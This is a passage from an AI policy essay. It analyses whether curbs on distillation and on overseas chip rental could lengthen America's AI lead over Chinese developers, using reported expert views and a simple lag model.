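Defences against distillation and limits on renting chips should affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that defences against distillation would hurt some Chinese developers sooner, by disrupting the post-training that produces smaller updates between major releases. Limits on renting chips would mostly hurt the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

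They should also affect different companies. ByteDance says it doesn't distil, so it should lose less from Anthropic's defences than Zhipu. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips.

These differences could help show which channel mattered most. If it was distillation, companies that relied on it should fall behind ByteDance, starting with agentic coding, where, in ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers have used distillation most. If it was rented chips, Moonshot should fall behind companies with enough chips in China, mainly in flagship models trained in 2027.

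In practice, several things make the causes hard to separate:

- *Overlapping exposure.* Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba than to any other company, and Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas chips. Moonshot is exposed to both measures too.
- *Delayed effects.* Developers can keep training on answers they collected before the defences tightened. Some data centres can go on serving Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 without a licence.
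- *Other changes.* Artificial Analysis revised its index, China proposed licences for exporting model weights, and some Chinese developers weakened their models' cyber skills before release. Any of these could change the measured lag.

The effect would also be small at first. If the diffusion rate roughly halved, the lag would grow in the first three months by 1.1 months for a follower that does a fifth of its research itself, and by 0.3 months for one that does four-fifths. Epoch AI's estimate of the average open-weight lag had an uncertainty interval about four months wide, so neither change would show up clearly by the end of 2026.

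The most direct evidence so far comes from unnamed people inside or close to Moonshot and Zhipu, who told Reuters that defences against distillation had slowed both companies. But a late release doesn't show how much worse a company's models are than they would have been without those defences.

By late 2027 the combined effect should be easier to see. If the Chinese lag has grown to well over nine months, that would suggest followers had borrowed a large share of their progress or depended heavily on foreign chips. A lag still near six or seven months would be harder to interpret, because followers might have been doing most of the work themselves or might have found replacements for what they lost.

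### From a longer lead to a decisive one

A few extra months of lead would be worth much more if capability were growing very quickly. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and half of that progress comes in the last three months. Suppose a follower stays six months behind. By Gan's equations, it trails by 6% of that total progress when the leader starts and by 71% when the leader finishes. Lengthening the lag to nine months raises the final figure only to 82%, so in this scenario the acceleration widens the gap much more than the three months that closing a channel might add.

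There is some evidence that progress is already accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports on an investigation by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, into how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the usual 15 ECI points a year, a six-month lead would be worth about 15 points instead of 7.5. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration. IFP is much more confident that companies are moving towards automated research than about how far it will speed up AI capabilities.

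Closing channels would add to the effect of acceleration. If the leader doubles its speed and the diffusion rate halves, a follower that does a fifth of its own research ends up 13.5 months and 27 units behind, twice as far as if only the leader's speed had changed. This is the strongest argument that closing the channels could help produce a decisive lead. It assumes that the follower's own research doesn't speed up, although followers can also use AI to do research.

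A leader could lengthen its true lead further by withholding its best models. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. Suppose the follower in the example can borrow only from released models. If the leader starts holding each one back for six months, the follower's true lag grows to about 10 months after a year and 12 in the long run, while the lag in public scores returns to six. If the follower's own research supplies 80% of its speed, the true lag after a year is only 7.5 months. Departing researchers would reduce these gains by taking methods to rivals before release.

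Withholding models costs the leader revenue. It also limits what the leader can do with its lead, because a company can't use a model widely in the economy or the armed forces while keeping it from everyone outside the laboratory.

Most measures against China don't change American developers' leads over each other, so they may lengthen America's lead over China without giving any one company a decisive lead.

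Rivals might respond by becoming more self-reliant. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, expects China to reach advanced AI capability within a few years anyway, and argues that cutting off access would encourage authoritarian states to develop frontier AI without American input. Some Chinese AI bosses already think that relying on distillation will keep China permanently in second place, according to Hindustan Times. Researchers in China also suggest that AI systems able to build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. Closing the distillation channel could push those companies to build that infrastructure sooner.

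In the equation, self-reliance means that $a$, the follower's own research speed, rises as $d$, the diffusion rate, falls. If $d$ halves, a follower with an $a$ of 0.2 units a month would need to triple it to 0.6 to stay six months behind, while one that started at 0.8 would need only 0.9. The self-reliance argument is therefore strongest when followers already do most of their own research, which is also when closing the channels adds the least lead. Self-reliance also creates a risk for the leader, because a follower can't overtake it by borrowing but eventually will if the follower's own research becomes faster than the leader's.

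China would find it hard to become self-reliant without enough chips. A speaker in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argued that China was becoming more reliant on American technology to stay six to eight months behind. Khan's centre projects that if other countries stopped selling China chipmaking tools, it could produce about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. VOA reports that Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, though the move to domestic hardware could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to restrictions. Triolo called 2027 critical for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

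Closing the channels seems much more likely to add a few months to a lead than to make it decisive. America's four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb wasn't decisive, and none of the published estimates of the lag without distillation comes close to four years. If the leader's progress accelerated very quickly, a few extra months could be decisive, because the leader might do in that time what would otherwise take years. But such a leader might pull decisively ahead even if the channels stayed open.

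A lead can be useful without being decisive. Fist and colleagues want a longer American lead over China to give more time to manage AI's risks and to strengthen the American position in international negotiations. If a developer needs three months to test a dangerous model before releasing it, an extra three months of lead would offset the delay.
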